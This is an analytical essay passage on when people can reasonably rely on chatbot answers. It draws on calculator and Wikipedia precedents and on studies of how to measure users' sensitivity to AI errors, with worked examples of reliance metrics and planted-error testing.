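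Both results may be right, since this study did not repeat the Turkish experiment. The undergraduates most often asked the AI to explain concepts, while the school students most often asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. That comparison is tentative, because students chose how to use the AI and only about seven used it this way. The GPT Tutor result is firmer evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers assigned classes to it at random. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit from AI that teachers had shaped.

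### Which of the four features an AI answer has

AI answers cover a much wider range of subjects than a calculator does. A calculator also leaves the user to decide which calculation to do, so she still does some of the work even when she checks nothing. LaCour and colleagues included a problem on which the calculator worked normally, −5.25², and only 7 of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Most students multiplied 5.25 by itself correctly but gave the result the wrong sign. A chatbot would take the whole problem, including the choice of method. More students would probably have got the right answer that way, but they would have skipped the step that showed what they did not understand.

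AI errors are rare for some kinds of question and common for others, and users often can't tell which kind they are asking. Bastani and colleagues argue that ChatGPT differs from calculators in the breadth of skills it can replace and in how often it is wrong. As AI systems improve, they make fewer errors but can replace more skills.

Language models largely lack the stability of calculators. They generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. Each new version of a chatbot also needs its own test, whereas a calculator that passed a test ten years ago will almost certainly pass it today.

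Whether a rough check is possible depends on the question. If the patient asks how much of a syrup contains 250 milligrams of a drug, and the label gives 50 milligrams per millilitre, the answer is 5 millilitres, or about a teaspoon. She would probably notice if the chatbot told her to take ten teaspoons. But when she asks whether two tablets are safe together, a false "yes" looks as plausible as a true one, so she has to check it against another source.

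People can restore some of these features by design. GPT Tutor was given correct solutions to a known set of problems, so it rarely made mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British mathematics lessons in which human tutors reviewed messages drafted by an AI system and approved the vast majority without edits. The drafts may well have been good, but the calculator experiments are a reason to include some wrong drafts before concluding that the tutors were checking them.

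### How far the precedent reaches

The calculator precedent supports relying on an AI answer without checking it if testers have found that the same version of the system makes very few errors on that kind of question, and if the user can tell that her question is of that kind. Converting a dose might meet both conditions. Some chatbots pass arithmetic to a separate program, and that step has nearly all of a calculator's advantages, although the chatbot still chooses which calculation to run. The precedent also supports giving learners such tools if they keep practising without them.

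The comparison with calculators does not support dependence on AI answers in general, and it gives no reason to expect users to catch the AI's errors. Calculators mostly left skills intact, but a school cannot assume that AI help will do the same. It has to test students without the AI, as the Turkish experiment did.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on who loses it. The patient was never going to learn pharmacology, so she gives up little by asking a chatbot instead of a pharmacist. A pharmacy student who copies her practice answers from a chatbot may lose much more. Her future patients may too, because they will rely on her to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

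## Comparing the case with encyclopedias and Wikipedia

Unlike a calculator, an encyclopedia contains a fair number of mistakes, and they look just like the rest of the text. Most readers can't spot them and don't try, but people still think it reasonable to look things up in one. This makes encyclopedias a closer precedent than calculators for AI answers, which also cover almost any subject in fluent prose.

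Readers had several reasons to defer to a printed encyclopedia. Experts often wrote the entries, and experienced editors checked them before publication. Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005) says Encyclopædia Britannica had an editorial board that included Nobel laureates and Pulitzer Prize winners. The publisher also had a reputation to lose. Every copy of an edition had the same text, so a reviewer who found a mistake in one copy had found it in all of them, although readers had to wait for the next edition to get the correction.

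The publisher's name probably mattered more to encyclopedia readers than the authors' names. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, Fallis (2008) points out that general encyclopedias rarely list who wrote each entry, and that a reader who had the name would seldom have time to research it. He concludes that people trust an entry because they trust the process that produced it.

### Open revision in place of editors

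Wikipedia, which began in 2001, instead lets almost anyone change an article, and usually no editor has to approve the change before readers see it. Volunteers write the articles and largely enforce the rules themselves. They must support claims with reliable published sources, leave out original research and write from a neutral point of view. MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* calls these policies the volunteers' social contract.

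Each Wikipedia article also has a history page, which preserves every earlier version, and a talk page, where contributors argue about changes. When contributors dispute an article's accuracy, they can put a warning at the top. Britannica's readers could not see its editors' disagreements.

Many Wikipedia contributors are anonymous, so a reader usually cannot judge an article by its author. *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia* (2009), an article in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, reports that the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen concluded that relying on Wikipedia means "trusting not the man, but the system". She thought a mature article, which represents the consensus of many editors, might count as the testimony of a group. But she compared Wikipedia as a whole to a child, whose word an adult should examine before accepting.

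### Nature's comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a test comparing Wikipedia with Britannica. Its news staff chose 50 science topics and sent each pair of entries from the two websites to an expert, without saying which entry came from which site. They received 42 usable reviews and counted the problems reported. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, later used the raw data to calculate how much the entries varied.

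| | Britannica | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept | 4 | 4 |
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 123 | 162 |
| Average per entry | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation (how much entries differed) | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Wikipedia had more entries with no errors, but two of its entries had more errors than any in Britannica. The entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. With so much variation and only 42 pairs, chance could explain some of the gap between the averages. The gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two sets of entries are treated as separate samples, though a comparison within pairs might give a firmer result.

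Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demands that Nature retract its comparison and argues that a headline saying Wikipedia "comes close" was hardly justified when Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. The company also objected that Nature had used material from its yearbook and its student encyclopedia. It said Nature had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted topics covered in the rest of the article as omissions. It complained that Nature had assembled the entry on the aldol reaction from two articles and added its own linking text. It also said Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims, and that one reviewer had wrongly marked the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone as an error.

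Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that any reviewer mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from. It had also used excerpts from both to keep the lengths comparable, and it noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the errors attributed to it.

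The reply about blind reviewing seems to support the comparison between the two encyclopedias, but not the error totals. If Britannica was right about every point it disputed, its count would fall from 123 to something above 61, and Wikipedia's would presumably fall too under equally close examination. Blind reviewing also doesn't correct for the use of excerpts. A reviewer who sees only part of an article will report omissions that the full article doesn't have, which hurts whichever encyclopedia had more of its text cut. The study is therefore fair evidence that the two were in the same range for science in 2005, but weak evidence of how many errors either contained. Researchers who have pharmacists score a chatbot's replies can avoid these problems by showing them whole replies, checking their corrections and counting dangerous errors separately.

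In 2006, Magnus had a few philosophers compare entries without knowing their source, and their verdicts ranged from "just bizarre" for bioethics to exemplary for phenomenology. George Bragues (2007) examined the articles on seven famous philosophers and found significant omissions but no outright errors. Fallis cites a 2007 study by Devgan and colleagues that found the same for medical topics. However, an omission can be as dangerous as an error, because if an article on a drug leaves out an interaction, a patient may well conclude that there isn't one.

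### Whether a reader can judge an entry

Fallis thought Wikipedia was reliable enough for many purposes. He argued that the fairest comparison was with the websites people would find through a search engine if Wikipedia did not exist. He also valued how much people could learn from it, how quickly, and how many could do so, and thought these benefits might outweigh a small loss of reliability. He still recommended an independent source for decisions about medical treatment, but admitted that people often use the easiest one.

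Fallis also considered Wikipedia verifiable, meaning that readers can easily find out whether a claim is accurate. They can read the talk page, compare earlier versions, and look up what else a contributor has written. Wikipedia also displays prominent disclaimers, whereas Britannica insisted on its accuracy, so he suspected that people were more likely to overestimate Britannica's reliability.

Magnus was less confident. He argued that Wikipedia frustrates, to varying degrees, all five of the methods he would later apply to chatbots. One method is to judge a claim by whether it sounds plausible, but Wikipedia's contributors have usually already removed whatever sounds absurd, so the false claims that remain are the plausible ones.

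Magnus illustrates this with an imaginary test that passes every true claim and rejects 95 per cent of false ones. If contributors add 100 claims and 90 are false, the test leaves 10 true claims and about 4.5 false ones, so nearly a third of what remains is false. Magnus deliberately chose a pessimistic starting point. If only 10 of the 100 claims were false, about one in 180 of the surviving claims would be false. In both cases, removing the claims that fail the test makes the article much more accurate, but a reader who applies the same test again will reject none of the false claims that remain.

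A reader may test an article against what she already knows. If she knows a little about black holes, she can check the basic claims, but many contributors have already checked those, and they may be the only claims anybody has corrected.

In reply to an earlier version of the argument, Fallis said that removing absurd claims protects people who would not have recognised them as absurd. Magnus accepted this but said it addressed only whether Wikipedia was a good thing on balance, whereas he was asking how a reader should decide what to believe. Both questions also arise for chatbots, since their developers remove the most obvious mistakes too.

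### How long mistakes last

People keep adding errors to Wikipedia and removing them, and a count of errors on one day does not measure this turnover. An article that gains one false claim a month will contain about four at any time if each lasts four months, but almost always none if each lasts an hour.

The best-known case of slow repair concerns John Seigenthaler, a journalist who had once been an assistant to Robert Kennedy. In 2005 someone changed Wikipedia's article about him to suggest, falsely, that he had been involved in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed up for more than four months. Seigenthaler described what had happened in *USA Today* that November, and the case became a standard argument against Wikipedia. Still, removing the passage once corrected the article for everyone who read it afterwards.

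Reported repair times range from minutes to months. Viégas and colleagues (2004), cited by Fallis, found that contributors typically corrected vandalism within a few minutes. In the same year, Alex Halavais added 13 false claims to various articles from one account, and all were removed within three hours. But a user had noticed one and then checked the account's other edits, so the 13 corrections were not independent. Magnus tried to avoid this effect by planting 28 isolated fibs in the biographies of philosophers. Contributors removed or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours, after which he removed the rest himself. The journalist Dan Tynan reported that a harmless fiction he added to an executive's biography lasted three months, through nearly 200 edits.

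These results are about two decades old, and their methods differ too much to average them meaningfully. But they suggest that how quickly an error is corrected depends on how easy it is to notice. A page replaced with insults is easy to spot, while a wrong date in a philosopher's biography may need a reader who knows the right one.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus says that people never fully answered the early worries about Wikipedia and to some extent simply got over them. He attributes this partly to lower standards, but also to changes in Wikipedia's policies that made it harder to introduce misinformation. He finds it unclear what the corresponding changes to chatbots would be.

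### The few who check a shared text

Wikipedia's citations let each reader check what she reads, but readers hardly ever do. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English edition, excluding editors and automated programs, used references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked through to a cited source on 0.29 per cent of page views. The rate was 0.56 per cent on desktop computers and 0.13 per cent on phones. Over the four weeks, 93 per cent of the 24 million web addresses cited in articles received no clicks.

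Even these figures probably overstate how often readers verify a claim. Short articles had a click rate of 0.68 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for long ones on similar topics, and readers clicked less after an article grew substantially. Piccardi and colleagues infer that people mostly open sources when the article lacks the information they want. Some readers look at a source without opening it, but desktop readers held the cursor over a footnote on only 1.4 per cent of page views.

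Dependence on Wikipedia can be warranted because a few people check a text that everyone shares. If each reader had to check, almost nobody's dependence would be warranted. Even rare checks add up across so many readers. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on how people use Wikipedia, reports more than 14 million clicks on references in one month of 2019. Piccardi and colleagues excluded editors' own checks from that total, and those probably matter more.

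A simple model shows how this works. Let c be the chance that a single reading of an article leads to the repair of a given error. The chance that the error is still there after n readings is

(1 − c)ⁿ,

and on average about 1/c people read the error before someone repairs it. Suppose that one reader in 300 opens a source, and that one in ten of those finds the error and has it corrected, so that c is 1/3,000. The error then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 readings and a 5 per cent chance of surviving 9,000.

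The one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, and many clicks will be on sources for other claims. Still, the model helps explain why repair can be so slow. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, about 83 per cent of the articles that anyone opened in the four weeks had fewer than 300 views. At 300 views a month, 3,000 readings take ten months. Fallis took some comfort in errors in unpopular articles misleading fewer people. They do in any one month, but if repair depends on readers, they also last longer and may mislead about as many people in the end.

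An individual can reasonably rely on a Wikipedia article without opening its sources, provided that enough other people check the article and that their corrections stay in it. She does not need to know who they are. Inspectors support a shopper's trust in a grocer's scale in the same way. This support would weaken if other people stopped visiting and editing the site, even if her own habits did not change.

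### When everyone gets a separate answer

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there is no shared page to correct. Suppose 30,000 people ask whether two tablets are safe to take together, the chatbot wrongly tells them all yes, and one person in 3,000 discovers the mistake. About ten people find the mistake, and the other 29,990 believe the answer. Each of the ten can correct only their own conversation, unless the developer learns of the problem and fixes it. If the same false claim had been on Wikipedia, and the first person to discover the mistake had corrected it, about 3,000 people would have read the claim.

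In reality the 30,000 would not all get the same answer, because a chatbot's replies vary. This could spare some users the mistake, but it also makes the mistake harder to find. A person who doubts a Wikipedia article can show someone else the same text or link to a dated version of it. If the patient tells her neighbour that the chatbot was wrong, the neighbour may ask it the same question, get a correct answer and conclude that the patient misread hers.

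Developers can repair errors for everyone, and they have one advantage over Wikipedia's volunteers, because a general improvement to a system could correct thousands of related mistakes at once. But outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened. Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have adjusted it to avoid that one embarrassment. In the second case, a slightly reworded question could bring the error back.

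Chatbots that search the web before answering are somewhat closer to Wikipedia, because a correction to a shared page they draw on can reach the next person who asks. If the page was right and the chatbot misreported it, the error exists only in the chatbot's answers, and editing the page will not fix it.

The Wikipedia precedent therefore supports unchecked dependence on an AI answer only if someone else is checking answers of that kind and the corrections reach other users. A tester can measure whether corrections reach other users by reporting a known error, then asking about it again from unconnected accounts in varied wording. If the wrong answers continue, the report has not helped other users. Outsiders will find it harder to assess whether anyone is checking the answers, because developers' testers work in private, while Wikipedia's contributors leave a public history.

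### Encyclopedias written by AI

An AI system can also write a shared text. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia. Musk considered Wikipedia politically biased and presented Grokipedia as an alternative. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), readers cannot edit articles but can suggest corrections for review.

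Grokipedia restores part of what chatbot users lack, because everyone reads the same article and an accepted correction reaches them all. But a reader who finds an error can't change the text immediately and argue for the change on a public talk page, as she could on Wikipedia. She depends on a review process that an AI system largely carries out. If that process rejects good corrections or accepts them slowly, the few readers who check articles will do little to help the rest. Testers could measure this much as Magnus did, by suggesting corrections to errors they have already confirmed and timing the response. They should also suggest some false corrections, since a process that accepted everything would be no better.

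*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. Many Grokipedia articles carry a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse, and these were on average 90 per cent similar to the Wikipedia article on the same subject, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share were reliable and a larger share unreliable. The study counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars in Grokipedia, and none of either site in the English Wikipedia.

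The study acknowledges that those two sites make up a trivial share of all the citations. Its reliability ratings come partly from Wikipedia's editors, so they reflect the standards of one of the two encyclopedias being compared. The comparison does not give an error rate, because a poor source can support a true claim. It also dates from the first weeks after the launch, and the articles may have changed since. Still, it shows that a long list of references is a poor sign of quality. Because readers open so few references, doubling their number may make an article look better supported without anyone checking more of it.

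### Citations that go round in a circle

The overlap between the two encyclopedias also means that a reader who finds a claim in both learns little from the second. Fallis made this point about websites such as Answers.com, which copied much of their content from Wikipedia and so were what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors. He thought readers could easily recognise a word-for-word copy. Magnus replied that a page copied a year ago may no longer match the current article, and that people also repeat Wikipedia's claims in their own words. So readers will tend to overcount the support for any claim that has been in an article for a long time.

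A false claim on Wikipedia can acquire a source that copied it from Wikipedia. Suppose someone adds an invented side effect to the article on a drug, without a citation. A journalist in a hurry repeats it in a newspaper, and a contributor who notices the missing citation then cites the newspaper. The claim now satisfies the citation rule, and a careful reader who checks the source, as Wikipedia's policies ask, will find the claim there and become more confident of something false.

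Readers can use Wikipedia's history page to detect this kind of circle. If the claim was in the article before the newspaper printed it, the newspaper may have copied it, and the reader needs an older source. Checking takes effort, but anyone can do it, and a person who finds such a circle can remove the claim for all readers.

AI answers could make circular citation both more common and harder to detect. A chatbot that learned the invented side effect from Wikipedia can word it differently for every user, so none of its answers will look like copies. Some of those users may publish what it told them, and a Wikipedia contributor may cite one of their pages, or another chatbot may find it in a search. Comparing dates will no longer be enough to detect the circularity, because the conversation that links the article to the new page is private. The patient might then check her chatbot's answer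 against a web page, find that they agree, and be unable to discover that both came from the same unsourced sentence.

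## Measuring sensitivity to error

An acceptance rate does not reveal which answers a user accepts, even when it equals the accuracy of the source. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how much this can matter when a question has two possible answers and rejecting one means choosing the other. If the source is right with probability r, and the user accepts a share A of its answers without being able to tell right from wrong, her expected accuracy is

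A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − r).

With both figures at 95 per cent, this comes to 90.5 per cent. A user with the same acceptance rate would score 100 per cent if she rejected only wrong answers and 90 per cent if she rejected only correct ones. The user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones therefore scores close to the minimum for her acceptance rate, and she would have scored 95 per cent by accepting everything.

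The same analysis sets a limit on useful scepticism. A user who accepts less than a fraction 2r − 1 of the answers must end up less accurate than the source, however well she spots errors. For a source that is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit is 90 per cent, because if she rejects more than 10 per cent of the answers, more than half of those she rejects must be correct.

### From acceptance to error sensitivity

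Error sensitivity is the share of correct answers a user accepts, a, minus the share of wrong answers she accepts, b:

error sensitivity = a − b.

A user's acceptance rate for correct answers minus her acceptance rate for wrong ones is 1 if she accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, and 0 if she accepts at random, however often she accepts. A negative value means that she accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index and use it to judge medical tests.

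Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have also studied the detection of AI errors with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. In its standard form, each answer gives the user some impression of how believable it is. Correct answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and she accepts every answer above some threshold. Her ability to tell the answers apart is then

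d′ = z(a) − z(b),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The theory is useful because it separates this ability from the threshold. The two users below are equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but one is much stricter.

| | Lenient user | Strict user |
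|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (a) | 98% | 69% |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 85% | 31% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error sensitivity | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Final accuracy on two-option questions, source right 95% of the time | 94% | 69% |

The strict user has three times the error sensitivity but much worse results, as the track-record argument would predict. An indicator should therefore report a, b, the difference between them, and the accuracy of the source. A low score also doesn't make dependence unwarranted if other people reliably check the answers first.

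### Counting only the answers that could change her mind

When a user accepts a correct answer, she may simply have agreed with it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer each question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. They ignore the questions on which the two agreed at first and calculate two shares from the rest:

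relative AI reliance = times the user switched to a correct AI answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her own correct answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right at first.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Questions | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
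| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | Switches on 24 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. She finishes with 78 right answers, compared with the 82 the AI alone would have got.

Over all 100 questions, she accepts 90 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 78 per cent of its wrong ones, so her error sensitivity is 0.12. On the 42 disagreements alone, she accepts 75 per cent of the correct answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so it is 0.15. The two scores are similar here, but the 50 questions she had already got right considerably raise her overall acceptance of correct answers.

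Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This user's reliance doesn't meet that standard, even though the AI raised her score from 60 to 78. The standard makes sense for a doctor whose employer could let the system decide alone, but it is too strict for a patient, who may have good reason to depend on a source she has no hope of improving on.

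The method also requires people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions people make no separate judgement beforehand, and that committing to a first guess may make them cling to it. Relative self-reliance is therefore a better measure for a pharmacist who checks a chatbot's work than for her customers, who may have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

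### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong answers

A user who accepts many wrong answers may trust the AI too much in general, or may trust it about as much as she should but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. The user in the example follows it on 30 (24 + 6) of the 42 disagreements, or 71 per cent.

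They then compare her score with three others:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and always keeping her own answer.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal user who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it.
- The matched benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score that an ideal user could reach at the actual user's reliance level.

If B is the actual score, the losses are

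reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

The benchmark depends on what the available information could reveal. Suppose first that an ideal user could detect every error. She would follow the AI on the 32 disagreements where it was right and keep her own answer on the other 10, for a total of 92 correct answers. If she could follow the AI only as often as the actual user did, on 30 disagreements, she would get 90.

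Suppose, more realistically, that the only clue to an error is a warning sign, such as a cited page that never mentions the drug. The sign appears on 12 of the 42 disagreements, and the AI is wrong on 7 of those and on 3 of the other 30. An ideal user would follow the AI on the 30 without the sign, keep her own answer on the 12 with it, and get 84 right.

| | Every error detectable | One warning sign |
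|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (R) | 92 | 84 |
| Matched benchmark (Rₘ) | 90 | 84 |
| Actual score (B) | 78 | 78 |
| Baseline (R₀) | 82 | 82 |
| Points lost through reliance level | 2 | 0 |
| Points lost through poor discrimination | 12 | 6 |

In the second case, the user follows the AI as often as she should. Showing her what the warning sign means might help, but telling her to trust the AI less would not.

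Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the American law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates what was possible because it assumes that an ideal user could tell every case apart, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

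Another reanalysis used Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap over the words of the review, but less discrimination loss. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by consulting her own judgement. Patients who ask about drug interactions may often be in the same position. In such cases the gap between benchmark and baseline is close to zero, and dividing the losses by it produces huge, unstable numbers, so it is safer to report them in points.

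### Planting errors

All these measures need wrong answers, and an accurate source gives few. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a tester who wants 50 natural errors must collect about 2,500 answers and have experts check them all. Even then, if users accept half of the 50 errors, the estimated acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

A planted-error test puts known errors among a source's answers and counts how many of them users reject, as researchers did with altered calculators. The tester can choose what kind of errors to include. But adding 50 errors to 450 correct answers makes one answer in ten wrong instead of one in 50. In principle the higher error rate doesn't matter, because a and b are separate from it, so the tester can measure them at one rate and calculate the results for another.

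People adjust their reliance to how accurate an AI seems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Dunning and colleagues (2024) that people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI and under-rely on less skilled AI. A test full of errors may therefore make users look more alert than they would be with a source that is almost always right.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows how much the mix of right and wrong advice affects the result. Its 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right on only half of them. Participants who saw the advice without explanations switched to it on 30 per cent of the occasions when it would have corrected them, and kept their own answer on 72 per cent of the occasions when it would have misled them. Their accuracy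 fell from 55.5 per cent to 53.9 per cent, so the advice seemed slightly harmful.

If the same people had behaved the same way with the system's natural mix of right and wrong answers, they would have scored about 64 per cent, assuming that their errors were unrelated to the system's. That is about nine points higher than without advice, but some 22 points lower than if they had accepted every answer. The test could not show this loss because half the advice in it was wrong.

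A tester can keep the natural error rate by planting very few errors per person. If 50 people each read 50 answers, one of which is wrong, the test produces 50 encounters with an error at an error rate of 2 per cent. Participants still have to read 2,500 answers in total, but they can all see the same questions, so experts have far fewer answers to check.

Invented errors may be much easier to notice than the ones a system really makes, so it is better to plant real errors collected from earlier tests. The tester should also report serious errors separately, because a user who misses one dangerous dose has not done well, even if they catch nine wrong opening times.

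Laboratory rules can also stop people from checking answers as they normally would. The larger of two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave each participant eight two-option factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open any links in the answers, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves, which allowed different kinds of answer to be compared under the same conditions. But someone who would look up a doubtful claim at home can't do so under this rule, and may therefore accept more errors.

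The researchers told participants afterwards that some of the answers might have been inaccurate. That would be too late in a test on real patients' questions, where the tester must reveal a planted error before anyone can act on it. Such a warning is likely to make a user more careful for a while, so her first encounter with a planted error is probably the most informative.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

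In the smaller study in the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer three questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was correct, participants' final answers agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13. Error sensitivity was therefore about 0.97 − 0.69, or 0.28. The sample is far too small for a general estimate, and the researchers give the numbers only as context. Participants were no less confident when they had accepted a wrong answer (an average of 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when they had accepted a correct one (5.97).

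The participants then answered the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself. So asking a chatbot to reconsider may reassure users more than it corrects them.

Participants valued explanations highly, and one said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more she or he could rely on it. The trouble is that an explanation can make wrong answers as persuasive as correct ones. If it raises a and b by the same amount, d, error sensitivity doesn't change, but the share of answers that the user handles correctly rises by

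(2r − 1) × d.

If a source is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation that made users 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, would raise this overall score by 4 points. A developer could easily mistake this gain for better judgement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experiment presented the advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

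Older results on explanations are mixed. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance changed only from 72 to 69 per cent. This looks like a real improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, although the first change was only just statistically significant and the second may reflect a small loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that only highlighted features, but people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Anyone who adds explanations to a chatbot should therefore test them on wrong answers as well as correct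 ones.

Sources helped the ChatGPT users more, at least when they opened them. Users reached a correct answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had accepted an answer about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. People also chose when to check, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

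Inconsistencies helped in a different way, by giving people a reason to look further. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car model came out in 2008 and later changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed, asked about each fact separately over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. As systems become more consistent, users will have fewer of these clues.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, and those who used the explanations tended to report more. One participant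 explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". On its own, a low trust score could therefore come from either a careful user or one who ignores good advice.

### When the model does better than its users

Measures of error sensitivity start from an existing answer, but in a conversation the user helps determine the answer. The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that language models alone did far better than members of the public who used them. A model's score on a medical benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how well patients will do with its help.

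Poor error sensitivity is only one possible cause of such a gap. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time when it has all the relevant facts, but only 50 per cent of the time when the user omits something important. If 30 users in 100 omit something important, about 81 of the 100 receive the right advice. If users then accept 90 per cent of the correct answers, only about 73 end up with the right advice. More than half of the loss occurs before users decide whether to accept an answer.

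Testers can find out where an error arose by giving people a medical case and letting them talk to the chatbot about it in their own words. They should record which facts each person mentioned, whether the answer was correct for the full case, and what the person decided to do. Then they can enter the full case themselves and see whether the answer improves. If it does, a form that asks for the missing facts is likely to help more than a warning to be sceptical. If the chatbot had all the facts and answered correctly, but the person did something else, more scepticism would make matters worse.

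### Questions without an answer key

All the measures so far require someone to know which answers are correct. But many requests for advice, such as whether to take a job or which of two suppliers to choose, have no agreed answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes examining how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. Vardi and Sedoc call the result a reliance certificate and have tested it on choices between two options.

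If the patient asked whether a laptop or a tablet was better for a college student, the tests might look like this. The last column shows the category that applies if the model's preference first changes at that tier.

| Tier | What the tester changes | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, but asks again ten times | The same question | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "A tablet or a laptop?"; "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
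| T2 | The situation, to a narrower one | An engineering student | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The situation, to a broader or related one | A high-school student | Basic Warrant |
| None | – | The preference never changes | Strong Warrant |

The patient's next step depends on the category. With No Warrant, she has no sign that the model has a settled preference. With Conditional Warrant, she needs to find out which version of the situation applies to her. Lange similarly advises reconsidering when the system may have missed a relevant fact, but here the tester looks for such facts in advance.

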